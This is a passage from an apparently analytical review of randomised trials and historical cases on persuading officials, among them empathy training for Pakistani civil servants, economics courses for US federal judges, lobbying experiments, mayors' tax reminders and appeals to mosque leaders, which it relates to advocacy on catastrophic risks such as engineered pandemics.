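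The explanation is possible, but the trial offers little support for it. Mehmood and colleagues concede that the model's predictions are ambiguous, so almost any result for the combined arm could fit it. The model also implies that the malleability lecture alone should reduce helping, but in the charity game it lowered the score by only about 2 points, well within the range of chance. To cancel the 20-point gain in the usefulness arm, the malleability message would have to lower the score by about ten times as much when combined with the usefulness message. The formula allows for this because it multiplies θ by y, but the researchers measured neither. Their only direct support is that officials in the malleability arm rated prosociality as less important.

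A simpler explanation is that adding a second message diluted the first. The combined lecture was about as long as the usefulness lecture, which Mehmood and colleagues cite as evidence that differences in attention do not explain the result. But fitting both messages into the same time probably meant that the combined arm heard a shorter case for usefulness. If losing a few minutes of argument removes the effect, the training is fragile, and a busy minister will hear many other messages on the same day.

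Chance may also explain part of the puzzle. The usefulness arm was ahead of the combined arm by about 12 points in agreeing to give blood and 18 points in volunteering, but neither gap is significant at the 5 per cent level. The gaps are clearly significant in the dictator and charity games, which are the trial's weakest measure of altruism.

### Unpaid games and small groups

Mehmood and colleagues describe the games as "non-incentivized", meaning that the players' choices did not affect their pay, so being generous cost them nothing. Even the placebo arm gave away half of the imaginary money on average in the dictator game. The officials also played the games after discussing the lecture and giving three examples of how they might apply it at work, all in the same session. Those in the usefulness arm had therefore just gone over the reasons for showing empathy, while those in the placebo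 arm had talked about macroeconomics.

The researchers doubt that officials were simply doing what was expected of them. They point out that officials in the usefulness arm gave more blood only in response to specific requests, that the malleability lecture was also about empathy but had no effect, and that the academy marked the courses independently. These arguments are reasonable, but the comparison with the malleability arm is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the usefulness and combined lectures gave officials a selfish reason to appear kind. The combined lecture's failure is stronger evidence that officials were not just doing what was expected, since those who attended it also heard the selfish reason.

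The size of the groups is a more serious problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a comparison of two groups of n people each needs a true effect of about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) standard deviations

With 53 people in each group, this comes to 0.54. Adjusting for the officials' characteristics can lower it somewhat. Mehmood and colleagues calculate thresholds from 0.2 for teamwork marks to 0.8 for blood appointments. Their estimated effect on appointments is about 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold, so by their own calculation the trial was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

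A trial this small tends to exaggerate the effects it finds, because only large estimates reach significance. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that theirs are too large by a factor of about 1.2, but the factor could be larger, depending on the true effects, which nobody knows. The estimated effect on agreeing to give blood has a standard error of 9.9 points, so it had to exceed 19.4 points to be significant. If the lecture raised agreement by 10 points, any significant estimate would have been at least 1.9 times the true effect.

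The researchers found that the arms were similar before the training in earlier blood donations, psychological assessments and most other respects. All but six officials gave the blood bank a definite answer. The researchers also reshuffled the officials among the arms 1,000 times on a computer to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as the real ones. They report that the main effects remained significant, and that they allowed for having tested 36 outcomes.

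Some results were weaker in one of their own checks, which used machine learning to adjust for the officials' characteristics. The effect on volunteering fell from 24 points to 13, and the effect on agreeing to give blood from 21 to 16. Neither was then significant at the 5 per cent level. The effects on the dictator game, the charity game, blood appointments and orphanage visits persisted. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that the usefulness arm differed in some way, but does not show how large the effect was.

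### The missing results on public spending

In their 2022 working paper, Mehmood and colleagues claimed that one year after the training, officials were at least 50 per cent more likely than the control group to choose social policies as part of their official duties. The trained officials also reportedly recommended to the finance ministry more than four times as much additional funding for these policies. If true, this would be the most important evidence, because it concerns what officials did with public money.

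The claimed effect on policy appeared only among officials who received both the usefulness lecture and the empathy book, so it rested on only part of a group of 53 people. The comparison was also unusual, because officials who did not receive the empathy book received the econometrics textbook, which the team was testing as a treatment in its own right. *Training Effective Altruism* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), an update to the trial's public registration, lists the empathy book as the placebo for that test. The team later registered a trial of econometrics training for Pakistani officials that used the same two books.

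The 2024 article in the *Journal of Development Economics* does not repeat the claim. Its abstract mentions blood donations, field trips and course assessments, but not spending decisions. The main text and first appendix contain no results on spending, and the main text does not refer readers to any elsewhere. Mehmood and colleagues explain in the main text that they registered three broad classes of outcome (social preferences, bureaucratic performance and thought leadership) and that the article covers the first two. The main text also omits a 2022 result on social media, where the usefulness arm had been more likely to write "we" than "I".

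The trial's registration history makes the spending claim harder to assess. Researchers register a trial in advance so that they cannot choose their outcomes after seeing the data. The original entry, *Training Elite Civil Servants in Soft-Skills* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2020), listed "job performance" as the primary outcome and social preferences, which the games measure, as secondary. It did not mention government spending. The researchers planned a control lecture on leadership and singled out only one idea as promising, the malleability of empathy, which later had no effect.

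The team added spending much later. On 13 March 2023, they updated their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), which records trials in economics, to include recommendations in 12 areas of government, one and two years after the training. They attached *Altruism and Policy* as the plan and deleted social preferences from the secondary outcomes, then removed "job performance" three minutes later.

By then they already had results for the first year, so the plan could be a genuine prediction only for the second. The New Economic School (NES), where Mehmood works, announced that he had presented the first-year results at a development economics meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research, and the 2022 paper dates that meeting to 2021. The plan also includes both the hypothesis that the training affects at least one of the 12 areas and the hypothesis that it affects none, so one of the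 two had to be right. The main hypothesis, which is more specific, is that officials would spend more on health and education and less on their own security and offices, with no change in the other eight areas.

The omission may have an innocent explanation. The plan has its own title and covers two years of data, which suggests that the authors intended a separate paper on spending. Journals also often ask authors to narrow an article. Leaving the results out does not show that they were wrong, but the fourfold increase is too uncertain to rely on until the authors publish the full data behind it and other researchers have examined them.

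Mehmood and colleagues call their findings a first wave of evidence that others need to replicate, with officials elsewhere and with the general public. Nobody appears to have published a replication yet. A good one would use real money in the games, give the usefulness lecture to several hundred people and add an arm that appeals to concern for others without mentioning careers. It would also track participants' decisions at work, as researchers have done with American federal judges who attended an economics course.

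Even a successful replication might have little bearing on catastrophes. The researchers expected empathy training to have no effect in eight areas, including officials' spending on disasters. Some of the extra money for health might still pay for pandemic preparedness.

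## Economics courses for United States federal judges

Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of the federal judges in the United States took an intensive course in economics. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared what these judges did in court before and after the course. They report that afterward the judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. These were real decisions with the force of law, whereas the altruism trial in Pakistan, which Chen also worked on, relied largely on games and field trips. However, judges were not randomly assigned to the course, and the result for regulatory agencies depends heavily on how the economists weight the votes.

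### The Manne Institute

Henry Manne founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. He was a leading figure in law and economics, a movement that assesses legal rules mainly by their economic efficiency. The movement had close ties to free-market economists in Chicago. The details about the institute and its effects come from the article's manuscript, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), whose abstract is almost identical to the published one.

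The first courses lasted three weeks and later ones at least two. Manne's centre paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. A *New York Times* reporter watched 19 judges study six days a week, from nine in the morning until ten at night or later on some days. The subjects included supply and demand, property rights, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics, and the teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Although the list of teachers looked politically balanced, George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that the liberal economists had to teach unfamiliar or harmless topics and that Samuelson usually talked about personal investment.

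Business foundations and corporations provided much of the money. The *Washington Post* counted 105 corporate contributors in 1980 and noted that such companies almost always had a case before some federal judge. Manne recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, emphasizing antitrust law, and getting the money from all of them within weeks. To avoid the charge that donors were choosing the judges, he opened the course to every federal judge and admitted applicants in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than he had places for. Both Democratic and Republican appointees attended, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, praised the teaching.

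### How the study works

Federal district judges hear cases alone and sentence criminals. Circuit judges hear appeals in panels of three, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1 per cent of their decisions. Ash and colleagues matched course attendance records to published circuit-court opinions from 1970 to 2005 and to about a million district-court sentences from 1992 to 2003.

Most courts assign cases to judges at random, so judges on the same court in the same year hear similar cases. The economists could therefore make a within-person comparison, in which they set each judge's change after the course against that of colleagues who attended in other years. In simplified form, they estimated

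outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × after + chance

Here "after" is 1 once the judge has attended and 0 before, and γ is the effect of the course. Suppose Judge A attends in 1980 and Judge B, on the same court, attends in 1984. If A's rate of voting against agencies rises by 20 percentage points after 1980 while B's rises by 5 points over the same years, γ is 15 points. This is right only if A's rate would also have risen by 5 points without the course.

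Ash and colleagues excluded judges who never attended from the main comparison, because those judges' decisions were already following a different trend. Some younger judges, for instance, had probably learned economics at law school. The main results therefore cannot show how judges who did not want to attend would have responded. They also mainly capture short-run effects, because the comparison judges either took the course soon afterwards or had already taken it.

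The economists measured economic language by starting with a list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs", which are rare in judicial opinions. They used software that identifies which words appear in similar contexts, and scored each opinion by how close its vocabulary was to those terms. For regulatory cases, a computer coded whether each circuit judge voted against the Environmental Protection Agency or one of several labour agencies.

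### How large the effects were

Figures in brackets in the table are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. "Short run" means within about five or six years of the course, and SD stands for standard deviation.

| Outcome | Short run | All years | All years, including judges who never attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language in circuit opinions | +0.36 SD | (+0.03 SD) | (−0.06 SD) |
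| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 points | +17.2 points | +10.4 points |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | +30.4 points | (+5.1 points) | (−4.9 points) |
| Conservative votes in other cases | (+5.9 points) | (+2.8 points) | (−0.8 points) |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6.1 points | +4.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Length of prison sentence | (+20%) | (+8%) | (+9%) |

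Judges used more economic language soon after the course, and their use of it stayed significantly higher for three years. The effect was larger before 1987, when these ideas were newer to the courts, reaching almost half a standard deviation. Judges also sent more defendants to prison from the year they attended. That increase was clear for two years but less certain by the third and fourth. The effect on votes against agencies shows no sign of fading.

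There is less evidence than the figure of a million sentences suggests. The short-run estimate for prison uses about 71,000 of those sentences, the estimate for agencies uses 2,639 votes, and the 30-point rise in conservative votes is based on only 800. In antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to his donors, the economists found too few cases to establish an effect.

The economists made larger claims in earlier drafts. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) also listed laxer antitrust enforcement and more conservative rulings in economic cases among their main findings, but the published abstract mentions neither. The Why Axis' *How an ideological boot camp turned the federal judiciary conservative* reported from an earlier draft that the course might explain a third or more of the rise in judicial conservatism on economic issues. Ash and colleagues now attribute 10 per cent of the rise in judicial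 conservatism to the course. They multiply the 5-point rise in conservative votes by the 40 per cent of circuit judges who attended, which gives 2 points of the total 20-point rise. But the 5-point figure has a standard error of 7 points, so the true share could be zero, or it could be more than a third.

In a 2018 blog post, *As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, Naidu and Ash wrote that trained judges influenced colleagues on their panels who had not attended the course, and that those colleagues then used simple economic ideas in their own opinions. Ash and colleagues drop this claim in the later manuscript, where they find little evidence of such influence, either across a whole court or within a panel. They estimate that going from no trained colleagues to all trained colleagues would lower a judge's rate of voting against agencies by about 3 points, with a margin of error of about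 21 points either way. Colleagues could therefore have had as much influence as the course itself without the study detecting it.

### Whether attendance was as good as random

Judges may have signed up because their views were already changing. Manne's queue makes this less likely, since judges who applied late had to wait for a later session and so did not fully control when they attended. But the timing was not random, because judges still chose when to apply.

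Ash and colleagues checked for this and found that, among judges who attended, neither the party of the president who appointed them nor their earlier use of economic language or votes against agencies predicted the year they went. Older judges tended to go earlier. The results for language and agencies held when the economists used only the years before 1987, when the queue was longest. Judges also heard no more economic cases after the course than before, so a change in their workload doesn't explain the results.

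The finding on votes against agencies did not pass every check, because judges were already voting against them more often in the three years before the course. This earlier shift disappears in some versions of the analysis, such as when the economists allow each judge her own trend, and the effect of the course remains. They concede that they cannot fully rule out that judges were already becoming more conservative.

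The weighting is a bigger problem. Ash and colleagues give each judge's year equal weight, so a vote counts for more if the judge cast few that year. When they weight every vote equally instead, the short-run effect on agencies falls from 16 points to −1, with a margin of about 5 points either way. They attribute this partly to a larger effect in the early years, when courts heard fewer cases. But their figures hardly support this, because the estimate over all years is 17 points with or without the period after 1986. Capping the largest weights gives a short-run effect of about 12 points, which is not quite significant.

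The reported effect is also surprisingly large. In the full set of cases, judges voted against these agencies 87 per cent of the time, which leaves room for a rise of only 13 points. A 16-point rise is possible only if the judges who attended started below that average. The course may well have shifted these votes, but probably by less than 16 points.

The prison result is more robust. It is positive in all 24 versions of the analysis the economists ran, including those that count every sentence equally and those that include judges who never attended. However, the sentencing data begin in 1992, after the course had stopped turning applicants away, so the main argument for treating the timing of attendance as random does not apply. The result also fails a test that allows for irregular trends before the course.

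Independent evidence on language is mixed. The economist Siying Cao also studied federal district courts and found that education at law school, rather than training after appointment, predicts how much economic language judges use. Ash and colleagues find an increase among district judges after the course, but it is no longer significant after adjusting for characteristics that predict when judges attended.

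### What changed in the judges

The prison results suggest that more than the judges' vocabulary changed, because judges who had only learned professional terms would have written differently but ruled as before. Their new language also came from economic concepts, since they did not start using more statistical terms or writing more like legal scholars.

Many of the lessons were about beliefs. Armen Alchian, one of the teachers, told a class that he wanted "to show you that what you thought was bad really may not be". He imagined a capsule that would clean all the air in Los Angeles, and said he would refuse to crush it because poor black residents would then have to pay $20 a month more in rent. His argument makes a claim about how clean air affects rents, and relies on a concern for the poor that the judges presumably already had. A judge could accept it and rule against the Environmental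 Protection Agency without caring less about anyone.

The economic theory of punishment works in a similar way. In this theory, a penalty deters a crime if

penalty × chance of being caught > gain from the crime

If a fraud earns $1,000 and the police catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to cost the offender more than $10,000 to deter it. A judge who accepts this has a reason to punish more severely, even if she feels no more anger towards criminals. But the theory could also lead her to prefer fines, or to give more weight to the burden prison places on taxpayers and families. Criminal law was also not a major part of the course, so the link to deterrence is a guess.

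Ash and colleagues see signs of Friedman's influence in the sentences, since he argued in his lectures for legalising recreational drugs. The share of defendants sent to prison rose by about 5 percentage points for drug crimes and by 8 for other crimes, but that gap of about 3 points is around half its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The course also promoted a value, because the movement treated efficiency as the main goal of law, not just one effect to consider. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, said the basic lesson he learned was that "social good comes at a price". He began to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. His votes would look the same whether he had noticed costs he used to overlook or had come to give efficiency more weight against fairness.

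The circuit judges did not become more conservative outside economic cases, which suggests that the course did not change their politics as a whole. It probably changed their values somewhat, but mainly changed their beliefs about how policies work and taught them a method for weighing costs. According to Connecticut Public (2022), Naidu said that preliminary results looked strongest for judges appointed by Democrats, who may have been less familiar with these arguments. The published abstract does not include that finding.

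Incentives and social ties may also have contributed to the effect that Ash and colleagues measure. Manne's centre sent judges material after they went home and invited them to further events, and some took advanced courses. District judges who attended were more likely to win promotion from Republican presidents, and Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Ambitious judges might have noticed which opinions helped their careers. The measured effect could therefore include years of contact as well as the two-week course.

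The study attributes the course's success to the rigor of economics as a discipline. Professors with reputations to protect are more believable than open advocates because they can't simply say whatever suits a donor. This is plausible, but no other judges were given an equally lavish two-week course on another subject, so the study cannot separate the effect of economics from the effects of famous teachers and close attention.

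### Catastrophic risk

The most useful finding for catastrophic risk is that adults in powerful posts can change their decisions within a year or so of taking a course. However, judges are unusually well placed to act on a new idea. They hold office for life, face no voters and decide cases alone or in threes. They almost always have influence over their own cases and a duty to use it. A minister who takes a similar course still has to persuade a cabinet and a treasury, and may lack influence or not use it. Field trials of lobbying have also produced null results among legislators.

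The scale of Manne's course would also be hard to copy. He had corporate money, celebrated economists and a body of theory with textbooks, and he ran the course for more than two decades. He also needed the judges' full attention for at least two weeks, which few heads of government would give. The George Mason University Law & Economics Center's *Short Course on Economics for Judges* (2019) lasted three days and admitted 30 judges. That is a more realistic model for busy officials, but the study of Manne's course does not show whether three days would be enough.

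Part of the theory that Manne's institute promoted could support precautions against catastrophe. The law-and-economics test for negligence weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss, much as Shulman and Thornley do when they argue for spending on pandemics. But the judges apparently became less willing to side with agencies that protect workers and the environment, perhaps because their teachers talked more about the costs of regulation than about the disasters it prevents.

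The donors had an interest in that emphasis. The Center for Public Integrity found that sponsors including ExxonMobil, Pfizer and BP still paid for judges' seminars between 2008 and 2012, and that some judges later ruled in their sponsors' favour, although this does not prove that the seminars influenced the rulings. Companies that build AI or handle dangerous pathogens could also pay for courses, and they would have more money than most safety organisations.

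Even a well-meaning organiser might not be able to control how officials apply the lessons. Manne's course covered little criminal law, but if the estimate is right, judges sent about six more of every hundred convicted defendants to prison in the years after they attended.

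## Field trials of lobbying and research evidence on officials

Most ministers meet lobbyists, read briefing notes and go to conferences, whereas few will ever take a two-week economics course. Researchers have tested these more ordinary kinds of contact in randomised trials. Lobbyists had no detectable effect on American state legislators. Brazilian mayors probably became more likely to send tax reminders after a 45-minute talk, and Pakistani religious leaders gave stricter advice about masks after a single phone call.

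### Lobbyists in two state legislatures

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) describe four experiments they ran with three lobbyists between 2016 and 2018. The first took place in a Republican-controlled legislature in the south-eastern United States, where members had few staff and sat for about four months a year. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned for other veterans. The researchers gave him a list of 24 legislators and, for each one, drew four bills at random from 16 that would help veterans. He visited 22 of the legislators in their offices and explained the bills. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to 25 legislators on a separate list of 29. The researchers counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills, adding their names in public support.

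The other three experiments took place in a north-eastern state with a full-time legislature. In 2016 and again in 2017, a private college's lobbyist asked almost every member to tweet in support of two items in the state budget. He also sent each member a one-page research summary on one of the two items, chosen at random. In 2018 the president of an association of colleges emailed about half the members, chosen at random, and asked them to tweet in support of student aid. He did not contact the rest.

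| Experiment | Legislators | Public support without the information | Public support with it | Adjusted effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, advocate | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points (2.1) |
| Veterans' bills, staff member | Same 81 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 points (3.1) |
| College funding, 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| College funding, 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points (1.7) |
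| Student aid, 2018 | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The result for the advocate's visits makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely. We can learn less from the college experiments, because legislators hardly ever tweeted about the funding. In 2016 they sent three tweets on items the lobbyist had explained to them and six on items he had not.

The advocate's legislators cosponsored 13 of the 96 bills he was supposed to explain. Without a comparison group, he might have counted 13 successes, but at the rate of the legislators nobody briefed, the total would have been about 16. The conversion rates that campaigners report from briefing British politicians on AI need the same adjustment for support that might have come anyway.

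Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staff member more than a lobbyist. The raw figures favor the staff member, but two of the most popular bills happened to come up unusually often in his briefings. After the researchers adjust for this, his effect is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so it could be chance. The gap of about 5 points between him and the lobbyist could be too. There is better evidence of his influence from a trial the year before, in which Zelizer found that his briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. He probably did have some influence, but because only one person filled each role, he may simply have been better than the lobbyist at explaining bills.

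The experiments in the north-eastern state also left out the most powerful legislators. The researchers excluded party leaders because the college's lobbyist was not willing to leave contact with them to chance, and in 2018 they excluded key committee leaders too. All four campaigns also took place after others had drafted the bills or budget items. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help write a bill or win over the few people who decide whether it proceeds. Someone trying to persuade a head of government would want evidence on these cases.

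Two other trials that Camp and colleagues describe suggest that it matters who contacts officials and how. Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues (2022) had lobbyists talk to legislators' staff about an education item in the budget. Legislators' public support rose by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner, but the same kind of lobbying in the capitol building did not work.

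### Mayors and tax reminders

Brazilian mayors are closer to heads of government than state legislators are, because voters elect them directly and they can decide many local policies themselves. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in late 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding taxpayers to pay. A local instructor presented trials from several countries. In Peru, for example, simple letters had raised the number of people paying by 10 per cent, and letters that also mentioned that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 per cent.

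Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. Of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent sent them.

The researchers could not simply compare mayors who came with those who stayed away, because the mayors who came were younger and better educated. Instead they compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and worked out the effect of the session as

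effect of attending = difference in use of reminders / difference in attendance

Attending raised the chance of adopting the policy by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, which falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. Attendance differed by about 38 points between the invited and uninvited groups, so adoption must have differed by about 4 points. An organiser who invited 100 mayors could therefore expect about four more municipalities to adopt the policy, with a wide margin of error.

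Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and the session offered them a better way to get it, so a change in belief is enough to explain the result. Two years later, mayors who had attended and their tax officials estimated the letters' effectiveness more accurately.

However, some mayors may have acted because they had never thought of sending reminders, or because someone from a trusted organisation seemed to recommend it. The researchers admit that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. But the session had no effect on whether municipalities offered financial rewards for paying tax, which suggests that it did more than remind mayors to think about revenue.

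The trial is also a weak version of the test of electoral incentives proposed earlier. Mayors in their final term were about as likely as other mayors to attend the session and to adopt the letters. But only 16 per cent of the mayors were in their final term, too few to detect a moderate difference, and a reminder letter is unlikely to decide an election.

### How far officials change their estimates

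In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. They then showed officials the result of a real study and asked again. The change can be written as

new estimate = (1 − π) × old estimate + π × study's result

where π is the weight the official gives to the study. An official who ignores it has a π of 0, and one who adopts its result completely has a π of 1. In the first round the average was about 0.37. If an official expected a gain of 0.2 standard deviations and the study had found 0.6, a π of 0.37 would bring her new estimate to about 0.35.

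Officials varied widely around this average. About a quarter did not change their estimates, 15 per cent moved away from the study's result and 13 per cent went past it. Some of this is rounding, since officials could only answer in steps of 0.1. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but probably not enough. If sampling error is the only error, π/(1 − π) should rise in proportion to the number of people in a study. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high.

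Hjort and colleagues report that Vivalt and Coville (2020) found something similar among people attending a World Bank workshop on evaluating policies. Participants responded to a hypothetical study and gave it a median weight of 0.5. Many did not change their estimates at all, and participants paid too little attention to how precise the result was. They also responded more strongly when a programme did better than they expected than when it did worse. Hjort and colleagues looked for this bias in Brazil and did not find it.

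These results suggest that many officials will listen to evidence, at least for a few minutes and when nothing is at stake. An adviser warning of an engineered pandemic has no large trials to show them, and may have only expert estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. If officials pay little attention to precision, they may take such estimates too seriously, but they could be just as impressed by an equally imprecise estimate that the danger is negligible.

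### Training officials in econometrics

The three economists who ran the altruism trial in Pakistan also tried to teach officials there to tell good evidence from bad. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021), Chen and colleagues describe a lottery that gave officials either *Mastering 'Metrics*, a textbook on telling cause from coincidence, or *Mindsight*, the book on empathy used in the altruism trial. Almost all the officials had entered the civil service in the same year. They watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two essays and discussed the book in a workshop. The course counted for 5 per cent of their academy's graduation requirements.

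The researchers later asked the officials to choose between giving children deworming treatment and building computer labs in schools. Then they showed everyone a summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised earnings or employment in later life. Among officials who had studied econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent, entirely because those who had previously underestimated its effect changed their choice. The share did not rise among officials who had read the other book. Those trained in econometrics also offered to spend about four times as much public money on commissioning randomised trials, and scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's examinations on research methods and public policy.

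The effect on the deworming choice is very large, but the course had just taught these officials to prefer randomised trials and had rewarded them for essays on how they would apply the book. Choosing the policy backed by a trial was therefore close to a test of whether they remembered the lesson. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure on officials to please them by suggesting computer labs. They write in one place that almost nobody dropped out of the study, and in another that about a tenth did.

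In a 2022 conference abstract, Chen and colleagues went further and claimed that, a year after the training, these officials were twice as likely to choose policies backed by trial evidence in their official duties and tripled the funding for such policies. The economists made a very similar claim about the altruism lecture's effect on social spending, then left it out of the published article, so this claim deserves the same caution.

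In a minor result, officials who read the econometrics book were about as likely to visit an orphanage or volunteer in a poor school as those who read the book on empathy. The researchers take this as a sign that economics did not make officials more selfish. The result also suggests that reading about empathy did not make them noticeably kinder.

If trained officials demand better evidence, they may become harder to persuade about unprecedented threats. Nobody can run a randomised trial of preventing human extinction, and an official who has learned to distrust weaker evidence might instead fund something that can be tested in trials, such as deworming. A good course would also cover how to make decisions when trials are impossible.

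### A moral appeal to religious leaders

Vyborny (2024), in *Religious Leaders' Compliance with State Authority*, tested something closer to moral advocacy. In 2020 Pakistan's government agreed with a group of influential clerics that mosques could stay open during the COVID-19 pandemic if they followed 20 rules, including one that worshippers wear masks. Many mosques ignored the rules, and the authorities hardly enforced them. In the three weeks before a major religious holiday that July, callers working for Vyborny phoned the leaders of community mosques in Punjab. These men have a good deal of authority over their own mosques, though they are not officials.

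Each leader in the main comparison first answered a short survey about COVID-19. For 211 of them, chosen at random, the call ended there. With 213 others, the caller then stressed their importance as leaders, asked them to protect elderly and vulnerable members of the congregation, went through the main rules and asked them to commit to following them. Another 185 heard all of this plus religious arguments, such as sayings of the Prophet about avoiding the spread of plague and rulings by Islamic authorities abroad.

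Shortly before the holiday, a different caller posed as a local man asking when prayers would start and how to prepare. The leaders did not know he was connected to the study. Among those who had only taken the survey, 36 per cent told him that he had to wear a mask. The persuasive calls raised this by about 10 percentage points. The increase was 12 points without the religious arguments and 7 points with them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The religious arguments are unlikely to have added more than about 5 points.

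Leaders in the comparison group also received a call, so the trial does not support the conclusion that contact matters and the message makes no difference. Vyborny also compared leaders called for the survey with a further group who had received no call before the one from the man asking about prayers, and found no detectable difference in their advice. Contact alone therefore seems to have done little. The call without religious arguments was also a moral appeal, since it asked leaders to protect vulnerable people, so the trial shows that adding religious authority to a moral appeal did not make it noticeably more effective.

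The trial cannot show how much the moral part contributed, because the same call included the rules and a request for a commitment. Asking someone to promise something can change what he does without changing how he feels about it. To isolate the moral part, researchers would need to give some leaders the rules and the request without mentioning anyone vulnerable. Vyborny describes a trial in Bangladesh that came closer to this comparison, though with households. In it, Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks to some households as a way to protect others and to the rest as a way to protect themselves, and found no difference in the results.

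Lack of knowledge does not explain the effect either. Before the appeal, 69 per cent of the leaders correctly answered that people without symptoms can spread COVID-19 and that it can spread through coughs and sneezes without touch. The appeal raised the share of these leaders who said masks were compulsory by about 16 percentage points, while the estimated effect on the other leaders was slightly negative and well within the range of chance. Vyborny infers that the appeal connected what leaders already knew to their sense of duty towards the congregation.

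They probably had that sense of duty before the call. If so, the caller did not give them a new value, and the main obstacle was that nobody had asked them to act on the one they had. Vyborny puts the cost of this kind of persuasion at about $0.75 per leader. But she measured the effect within weeks and recorded only what leaders said on the phone, so nobody knows how many worshippers wore masks or whether the leaders still insisted on them by winter.

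### Why some requests worked

The idea that politicians will change easy, uncontested practices but not their public positions on bills explains some of these results better than others. Reminder letters and advice about masks fit it well. The American experiments fit it less well, because a tweet takes a legislator almost no effort, few people object to helping students, and nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on the veterans' bills. Public positions can also move, if Grose and colleagues are right about dinners and Yan is right about constituents.

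The benefit to the person who acts explains more. A mayor who sends reminders collects more tax for her own municipality, while a legislator who tweets for a college gets little for it unless her voters care. Calls from constituents may work because she learns from them that some voters do care. The mayors and religious leaders could also act without anyone else's agreement, whereas one more cosponsor rarely decides whether a bill passes. In terms of the six steps, the mayors and religious leaders had influence and could use it immediately.

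Trust in the source probably matters too. The lobbyist put the college's logo at the top of a page asking for money for colleges, so legislators had good reason to discount it. The Brazilian session came from the mayors' own association, and Vyborny's callers stressed that they did not work for the government. Only the comparison between the advocate and the staff member varied the source and kept everything else the same, and it was too small to be conclusive.

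On this reading, it should be fairly easy to persuade a health minister to make laboratories report accidents, as in the case described earlier, especially since this helps her avoid a scandal. It should be much harder to persuade her to support strict regulation of a powerful industry, because she would need her colleagues' votes and the companies would argue back. Nobody in these trials faced organised opposition on that scale.

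Most of the trials aimed to change beliefs. The lobbyists explained bills, the Brazilian researchers presented findings, and the econometrics course taught officials which findings to trust. Only Vyborny's callers asked people to act out of concern for others. None of the trials measured a decision about a catastrophic risk. Vyborny's came closest, but COVID-19 had already arrived when her callers phoned, and the appeal worked only on leaders who understood how the disease spread. A minister who doubts that anyone could engineer a pandemic would probably have to be convinced that it is possible before such an appeal could work.

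## United States presidents and biological threats, 1969 to 2026

Presidents have far more influence over a decision than the state legislators and mayors in these trials, but the only evidence about them is documents, recollections and the order of events. Four presidents made major decisions about biological threats between 1969 and 2026, and in three of these cases people have partly credited a scientist or a book.

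### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the American programme had only just come to fruition after 25 years. Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. Over the next three years the government destroyed its whole stockpile, though it continued research on defences.

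Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was a former colleague of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) recounts that Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. When Nixon asked Kissinger to look into the subject, Kissinger and Meselson happened to meet at an airport. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Meselson then gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. He also circulated papers privately, and the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists one from September 1969 on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had signed but not ratified.

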